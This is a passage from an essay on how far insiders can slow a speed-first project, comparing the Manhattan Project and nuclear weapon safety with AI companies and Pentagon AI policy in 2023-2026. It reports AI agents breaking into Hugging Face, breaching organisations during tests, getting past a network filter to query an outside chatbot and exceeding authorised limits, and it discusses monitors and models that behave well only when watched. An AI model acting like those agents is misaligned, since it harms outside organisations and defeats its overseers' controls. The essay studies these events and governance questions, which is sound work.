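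The Franck Report's forecasts were partly accurate. It said other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also said it was doubtful that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan offered to surrender days after the second one, though historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

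Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June and asked to see Stimson. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide falsely told him Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note that criticised the report for overlooking the lives the bomb might save. He also argued that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would not have adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. According to a Stanford University chronology, Compton took it to Los Alamos on 14 June, with copies for Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

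These four made up the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, which answered on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems, even though they had just recommended how to use an atomic bomb. The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

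The panel did ask the government to change one policy, by telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee reduced this to advice that Truman should mention the new weapon when he met his allies in July. Truman told Stalin in passing that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Even the scientists whom the leaders trusted most got only a small part of the policy change they asked for.

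Compton then had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Daniels asked about 250 people and 150 answered. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gives the options and the votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
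| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

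The result could be used to support conflicting conclusions. Compton wrote in his memoir that 87 per cent had voted for military use if other means failed, which is the sum of the first three rows. But the last four rows show that 85 per cent wanted something other than the most effective immediate attack. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base with people in it. The poll therefore gave anyone who had already decided little reason to reconsider. Daniels sent the figures to Compton, who forwarded them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project's district, but nothing suggests that Truman saw them.

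Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project in 1939 and served on Franck's committee, tried to reach Truman directly with a petition. His 3 July draft, signed by 59 people at Chicago, asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Szilard never submitted that draft, and softened it to attract more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. It had 70 signatures from Chicago, including Szilard's.

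Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted another 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, including his own, for a total of 137. Eugene Wigner had taken the petition to Oak Ridge, where the military authorities stopped people from circulating it. Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer persuaded Teller that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened to him.

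Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, so he gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to General Groves, the head of the project, on 25 July. That day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, when it reached Stimson's office and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in a secret file. Truman was still in Europe, and neither he nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

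Nichols, unlike Groves, had wanted the president to receive the petition. In his cover letter, he recommended forwarding the papers because this would make it easier to control scientists who had ideas about the political and social implications of the weapon, and to keep them to "proper channels". He apparently did not expect the petition to change anything. He saw a hearing for dissenters as a way to keep the project running smoothly. A researcher whose project has a formal complaints procedure should therefore ask what complaints made through it have ever changed.

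The authorities kept the argument from the public. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified again, and an officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until 1958. A censor also inked out parts of the Franck Report before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it in May 1946. Many of the petition's signers were junior staff and could not get the clearances to continue in weapons work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

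Groves held the petition back, but someone with much better access also failed to persuade Truman. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to give no warning. Gest, citing a 1958 article by the historian Alice Kimball Smith, describes how Bard resigned and then told Truman in person that the Navy had already bottled up Japan, so a full invasion would not be necessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. According to the newspaper article *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, Truman had also heard General George Marshall estimate 31,000 American casualties in the first month of an invasion. A leader weighing that estimate will probably not change his mind because 137 scientists are worried about the precedent.

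The same thing happened four years later, although this time the advice reached the president. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members had full clearances and were the commission's advisers by law. Truman overruled them three months later. He reportedly asked his senior officials whether the Russians could build such a weapon, and decided that if they could, the United States had no choice. Oppenheimer later lost his clearance, partly because of this advice.

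Some of the same scientists changed national policy once they could speak in public. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos lobbied against it, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The scientists did not get the international control they had hoped for, but they achieved more than they had from inside the project, and they owed their authority to having worked on the bomb.

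### Warheads that should never go off by accident

Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. Its engineers did not object to the arsenal, but from the late 1960s some of them became convinced that many of the older weapons could detonate in a crash or a fire.

Several accidents gave them good reason to worry. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later concluded that a simple low-voltage switch was all that had kept one of them from detonating. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968, the conventional explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion.

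In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon would detonate by accident. It had to be less than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. If the conventional explosive went off at one point, as it might if a bullet hit it, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT also had to be less than one in a million. If every weapon in a stockpile of 30,000 only just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would detonate in normal conditions over their lifetimes would be about 3 in 100,000.

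Confirming such small probabilities by testing would have meant crashing a million bombs, so Sandia's engineers looked for a design whose safety depended on simple physical facts. By the early 1970s they had one. They put the parts that fire the detonators inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through switches called strong links, which stay open unless they receive a particular pattern of signals that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Other essential parts, called weak links, are made to fail early in a fire, so the weapon should be inoperable before the heat can damage the strong links. The first weapon with the complete system, a version of the B61 bomb, entered service in 1977, nine years after Walske set his limits.

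The limits applied to new weapons, but the bombers were still carrying old ones. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes how Robert Peurifoy, who became head of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, tried to get the old weapons modified or retired. His colleagues burned and crushed components and found that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity where it was supposed to insulate. They showed a burned board to visiting officials. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission recommending that the government modify or retire the older weapons carried by aircraft.

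The Air Force resisted for reasons that made sense from its point of view. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, which commanders took as evidence that the weapons were safe enough. Modifying old bombs used money that could have bought new ones, and fewer bombers would be ready to take off during the work. An extra switch might also stop a weapon from working in a war. Weapon designers have long called this the "always/never" problem, because a warhead must always detonate when the president orders it and never at any other time. The Air Force cared more about "always" because commanders had to answer for it every day.

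The delay nearly led to disaster. In September 1980 an engine caught fire on a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The fire burned for about three hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Almost six years after Fowler's letter, the weapons on board still included bombs of a type that Peurifoy wanted to modify.

The Air Force changed its practice only when people outside the chain of command got involved. In the spring of 1990, the press and Congress took up the laboratories' concerns about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles off those aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee had also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole arsenal. They were cleared to see the evidence and were not responsible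 for keeping bombers ready. In their December report, they largely agreed with Peurifoy. They found that little more than half of the stockpile had Sandia's modern electrical safety system, 13 years after the first weapon with it entered service, and they called for safer designs throughout.

Cheney's order came 15 years and seven months after Fowler's letter, a period that covered most of Peurifoy's time as a senior manager. Peurifoy may owe some of his success to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet threat was receding, so keeping fewer weapons ready no longer seemed very dangerous, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert altogether. If Peurifoy could succeed only once the arms race was ending, he did not change much about how the country ran it.

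The Drell panel failed to change the design of the Navy's newest missile, the Trident II. Its W88 warheads sit close to the third-stage fuel and contain a conventional explosive that is easier to set off by accident than the alternative. A safer explosive would have been heavier, so the missile would have had less range or carried fewer warheads. The panel recommended that the government consider a safer design, but the Navy kept the original explosive, and the W88 still uses that type.

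### What made the programme change

Insiders generally won soonest when the hazard threatened the mission itself, and the remedy's price mattered as well.

| Warning | Did leaders expect the hazard to defeat their purpose? | Price of the remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb might ignite the air | Yes, along with everything else | Some physicists' time | Calculations began almost at once |
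| Uranium at Oak Ridge might start a chain reaction | Yes, they might lose the plant | Cadmium, more space and a partial redesign | A colonel agreed in five minutes and the redesign took months |
| Older warheads might detonate in a crash | Most thought it too unlikely | Money and fewer bombers on alert | The first major restriction came after more than 15 years |
| The Trident II's explosive might go off in an accident | Most thought it too unlikely | Range or warheads | The Navy kept the explosive |
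| Using the bomb on Japan might start an arms race | No, they expected it to end the war | The planned attack | No change |
| The hydrogen bomb would make the arms race worse | No, they feared being without one | The weapon itself | Truman overruled his advisers in three months |

Six cases cannot prove a rule, especially since they come from different decades and famous stories are easier to find. But we can test the rule against hazards that were clearly technical and did not threaten the mission. If it is correct, we would expect leaders to have dealt with these hazards much more slowly than with the uranium at Oak Ridge.

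Before the first bomb test, in July 1945, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two scientists at Los Alamos, warned that the explosion could drop dangerous amounts of radioactive dust on people living downwind. Groves disliked any precaution that might reveal the test, and the test could succeed without protecting the ranchers in the area. The Army did send teams to measure radiation and prepared to evacuate people, but it did not warn nearby residents. It moved nobody, even when the teams found high readings near some homes.

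Los Alamos was also slow to protect its own staff from an experiment that did not threaten the schedule. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core, which set off a burst of radiation that killed him. His colleagues continued to do similar experiments by hand. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory switched to remote control only after this second accident, although everyone involved understood the physics and remote control cost little compared with a plant.

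These cases fit the rule but make it less reassuring. Insiders could get leaders to respond quickly to a danger that the leaders expected to ruin their own plans, but ranchers and laboratory staff got much less protection from dangers that fell mainly on them. The response also depended on what leaders believed. An accidental nuclear explosion at an American air base would have been a catastrophe for the Air Force, but its commanders did not expect one, so they responded as if the danger hardly threatened them. Peurifoy spent years trying to change their minds.

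SUBSAFE is a partial exception because the Navy adopted a demanding design standard within months. But the loss of Thresher had already convinced its leaders that the hazard was real.

### Where AI misalignment belongs

Misalignment could belong in any of the three groups, depending on how likely someone thinks it is and what they think would fix it.

Leaders of a project built for speed would find AI misalignment easiest to accept as a technical hazard. A model that sabotages research or ignores an order is defective, and a commander would want it fixed. Like the Oak Ridge staff who handled uranium, the people using the model may be in danger because they don't know what it can do. An insider might then need only a simple safeguard, such as a monitor, a better test or tighter limits on what the model can access, comparable to using cadmium and spacing out the boxes of uranium at Oak Ridge.

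Other leaders may accept that a model could turn against its operators but think it very unlikely because no such catastrophe has happened, which is how the Air Force reasoned about its old bombs. Insiders would then be asking for a design standard, and would need to show that every new model meets it before training continues. They would be worse off than Peurifoy in one respect. He could burn a circuit board and show people the result, and his colleagues could build a switch whose safety followed from ordinary physics. Nobody has a comparable switch for a model's aims, or a calculation like LA-602 that could show the system was safe even with every danger exaggerated.

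Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI think no affordable fix will work in time, so they want the project to slow down a great deal or stop until people understand the problem better. Their reasons may be purely technical, but they are asking the leaders to change the programme's aim. A leader who thinks losing the race is the greater danger will hear this as an argument like Franck's.

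The two sides can therefore look at the same test results and disagree about what kind of problem they have. Suppose the leaders want to lose as little time as possible and think a misaligned model would set the project back by a year. The three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that setback by more than 25 percentage points, because three months is a quarter of a year. A researcher who thinks the model might escape for good does not see the loss as a year's delay, and would accept the three months to remove a much smaller risk. More precise measurements would help them estimate the probability, but they would still disagree about how much there is to lose.

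Compton's reported limit suggests that leaders in a race can accept a very strict standard if they believe everyone might die. The physicists who raised that possibility in 1942 were designing the bomb themselves, and they could agree on how to check it. AI researchers do not agree on how to calculate the chance of losing control, so leaders can choose the experts whose answer suits them. The Interim Committee had a similar choice between Franck's committee and its own Scientific Panel, and it followed the panel, which supported the decision it had already made.

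An insider can still try to present part of the problem as a hazard that the leaders will recognise. Segrè got a quick response when he asked a practical question about a particular container, and a researcher may get one too by showing that the project's own model falsified a result its commander relied on. But the leaders will probably approve the repair and carry on at the same speed. To get a long pause, the researcher would have to persuade the head of government, or someone outside the project with the clearance to examine the evidence and the power to act on it.

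## What safety staff have changed in AI companies and defence AI since 2023

Safety staff at AI companies are freer than Manhattan Project scientists were. They can publish, resign and talk to reporters, and some of their employers say openly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If insiders can slow a hurried project anywhere, they should be able to do it at these companies. Companies halted work several times in 2026, but public accounts do not describe safety staff ordering any of these halts on their own authority. In defence work, the customer sets more of the terms, and the influence of safety staff is harder to find.

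### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over the four years.

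The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, and OpenAI kept buying more. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total by 2026. The team apparently did not get even that fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

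In its ten months, the team produced research that people elsewhere could build on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to see whether a weak supervisor could get good work out of a stronger system. On language tasks GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as when it learned from correct answers. The team could choose its experiments and publish them, but it could not make the company provide the computing power it had publicly promised, even with the chief scientist in charge.

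### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

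A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, the others will carry on, and some of Anthropic's safety staff may have agreed with this. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when it is level with its rivals, and the promise no longer covers that situation. The leaders of a speed-first state project could make the same argument about China, and they could always decide that their lead was too small to stop.

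Anyone who had joined Anthropic because of the old promise now worked there without it. Staff could argue for keeping the rule, but the company's leaders had written it and could change it.

### What stopped work in 2026

Six months later Anthropic had paused some of its training anyway, and so had OpenAI. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August halts, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account of a wider pause in September. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Much of the halted training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

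| What the company halted | What had happened first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face. |
| Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. |
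| OpenAI paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. | On 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. |

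In the first three cases an AI system had already reached somebody else's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Safety staff presumably helped to investigate and to design the new controls, but the work stopped only after an incident. The Associated Press gave a different reason for the September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. That was also an incident, and it was likely to alarm a company's lawyers as much as its researchers. By then Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

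The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for working inside. People at OpenAI tested the model before its planned release and found a fault, and the release did not go ahead. But the published reports do not name anyone who could have blocked the release against the leaders' wishes. The leaders also had good reason to fear this fault, because a model that exceeds its instructions could cause another incident like Hugging Face. In the nuclear programme, too, leaders moved fastest on hazards that threatened their own plans. Most likely, the summer's incidents made OpenAI's leaders willing to listen and the tests showed them which model to hold back, and either alone might not have stopped the release.

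The effect on the pace of development is harder to judge. Two weeks is less than a sixth of the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end. Both companies slowed down temporarily after their systems had done damage, which is a much smaller step than slowing down because a researcher expects damage.

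Some people inside the companies wanted more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators within companies and coordinating the speed of progress across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the first step. Employees signed a letter with nearly the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had no power to halt training runs, and because chief executives were using almost the same words, it is hard to tell whether employees persuaded them or the reverse. It is also unclear how much the outside evaluators will be able to do. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

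The same article mentions a little-known Anthropic engineer who resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, after which President Trump made a series of policy changes. The resignation may have contributed, but the disclosures about escaped agents came in the same weeks in September, so nobody can isolate its effect.

### A Pentagon strategy that measures speed

The Pentagon had decided to prioritise speed before any of this happened. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

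The memorandum does not define alignment. A safety researcher would take it to mean that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. On that reading, Pete Hegseth, the secretary who issued the strategy, has decided for everyone below him that delay is a greater risk than misalignment. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, and elsewhere in the memorandum "alignment" refers to making policies consistent with one another. The sentence may therefore mean that a project should go ahead before every office agrees. "Alignment" could also refer loosely to how well a model suits its task.

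Under the first reading, an insider who wants a delay has to reopen a decision the secretary has made. Under the second, the insider can argue that the sentence does not refer to models that disobey. Even then, the project would not have to wait for the insider's office to agree.

The strategy also sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management and a platform that gives three million staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how fast each project deploys its systems and report the figures every month. It also ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The public part of the strategy sets no comparable measure of accidents or misbehaviour.

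New models must be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and the department is to make this a primary criterion when buying them. A researcher who needed six weeks to test a new model for deception would miss the target by 12 days. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff should remove obstacles to fielding.

Under the AI strategy, a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up and is in charge of the board, and he also receives monthly reports on how fast the projects are progressing. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, a manager responsible for the schedule cannot approve an exception alone. Most safeguards a researcher could negotiate with a project would not be set by statute, so the board could presumably waive them.

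Some of the rules the strategy waives will be worth waiving, because large bureaucracies accumulate approvals that protect nobody. The strategy also calls for quick feedback from users, which is a good way to find out that a model misreads maps or invents sources but is unlikely to reveal that it behaves well only when the stakes are low.

### OpenAI's researchers "in the loop"

Seven weeks after the strategy appeared, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 February, describes safety staff with security clearances working on a military deployment. Their position is unusually close to that of a safety researcher inside a military project.

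OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model running on the device itself. Its "safety stack" includes classifiers that help it check whether anyone has crossed its limits. It also refuses to supply models without safety training. Cleared engineers help the government use the system, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

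That last phrase could mean that the researchers review suspicious requests as they arrive, or that they give advice once a month. In discussions of weapons, a person in the loop usually has to approve an action before it happens, but OpenAI mentions no such approval. It says only that the researchers will help improve the systems over time. The published text gives them no stated authority to stop a test, a use or a deployment.

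OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. That decision would belong to its managers, so a researcher who noticed one dangerous use would have to persuade them to give up the whole deal. Whoever controls the classifiers in the safety stack may instead be able to block one kind of request and leave the rest alone. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the stack, but it doesn't say which employees exercise that discretion. If the cleared researchers do, they have a narrow but real power. A candidate for one of these posts should ask who can change a classifier and who can order that change reversed.

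OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows the system to be used for "all lawful purposes", but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes will not loosen the limits. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but the clause about human control refers to department policy without a date. The directive is not a statute, so an insider might one day see the company and the department argue over whether a waiver had changed what the contract permits.

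On 2 March OpenAI announced additions to its Pentagon agreement. The system may not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial brokers, and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation that month shows that at least some staff were unhappy with the deal, but OpenAI attributes the new wording to its discussions with the department and does not mention its employees. The additions concern surveillance and give the researchers no new authority.

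Amodei reportedly called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information obtained, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He was a competitor writing within hours of losing his own Pentagon business. Still, he was in effect charging that the safety layer makes the deal look legitimate, and OpenAI could answer much of that charge by publishing what the cleared researchers are allowed to do.

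### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. During talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's new platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on lawful use. The company gave up most of them but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

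Anthropic's technical knowledge shaped this refusal. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. People who test models can therefore influence what their employer will sell. But Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse, just as Google's leaders decided to sign despite Turner's counter-proposal.

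Once Anthropic delivered a model, its staff could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude's government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model themselves before using it, and Anthropic's role was to answer their questions.

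Anthropic's leaders met Hegseth on 24 February, the day the company's weakened pause policy took effect, though nothing public connects the two events. Hegseth called their concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline.

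In the same week, Anthropic accepted a ban rather than drop two limits on how customers use its models, and it loosened a limit on how fast it builds them. A researcher who mainly fears misalignment would probably have preferred that Anthropic keep the limit on development speed and loosen the limits on customer use.

The government acted under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the first designation. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do that. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a proper hearing beforehand. She also said that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

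On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of restrictions trained into the model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage,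 and that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The second designation remains in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it. Anthropic won a permanent injunction in California, but the government needed only one win to keep a designation in place, according to Herbert Smith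 Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

For safety staff at a military supplier, the September ruling matters more than the insults exchanged in February. They have the most influence over a model while the company is training it, and the court has allowed the government to treat restrictions added at that stage as a security risk. The National Law Review warns that the ability to push software updates might also be treated as one. OpenAI controls its own safety stack, which makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. If the warning is right, that control could also expose OpenAI to a ban whenever the Pentagon dislikes what a classifier blocks. The Pentagon can still ask for such safeguards, but suppliers now have a strong reason not to insist on them.

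Anthropic's refusal did not win better terms from the Pentagon, which had other suppliers, but the government stayed interested in the company. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber skills, and according to news reports in the court record, the NSA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic could refuse and still get a meeting because it had a model the government wanted, whereas a single researcher has nothing comparable to withhold.

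### The government's own testers

Some safety researchers already work for the state. In 2023 the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the government's standards agency. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, became its head of AI safety in April 2024, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. He was lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback that critics now blame for helping to start the AI race.

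In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and ordered it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

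The centre kept testing models through its first change of name. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Christiano was still there, and that many people thought the centre had some of the best technical talent in Washington. But nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to it. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested the technology only days before Anthropic took it offline. Its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet secretaries. The centre had equally little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

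The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, the lead author of the OpenAI team's 2023 paper, four days after he took over. He had worked at Anthropic after the paper, and some officials thought he was removed for that reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of the parent agency was also acting director.

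In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. The Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, although Congress had been asking why since August. Outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with what the government does next.

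The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, a tenth of what Anthropic could have received annually under its Pentagon agreement. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money, but it includes half of a two-year loan in the American budget, which raises that figure to $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

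The British institute has no power to block a model either, yet it seems to achieve more than the American centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute also works with the national cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Money and the freedom to publish must each explain some of the difference.

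Leung's second job supports an argument made in Washington for moving CAISSI closer to the president. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters hope the change will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the centre had little influence when it was further from the president.

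Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes, and Cairncross's part in the halt to publication gives them some reason to worry. The British institute shows that testers can work closely with government and still publish, but in Washington closer work with government has coincided with the halt. CAISSI's testers may now be persuading the White House to delay dangerous models, or they may be supplying results that nobody uses, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The first good evidence either way would be a release that the government delayed after CAISSI found a fault, with enough of the finding made public for other experts to check it.

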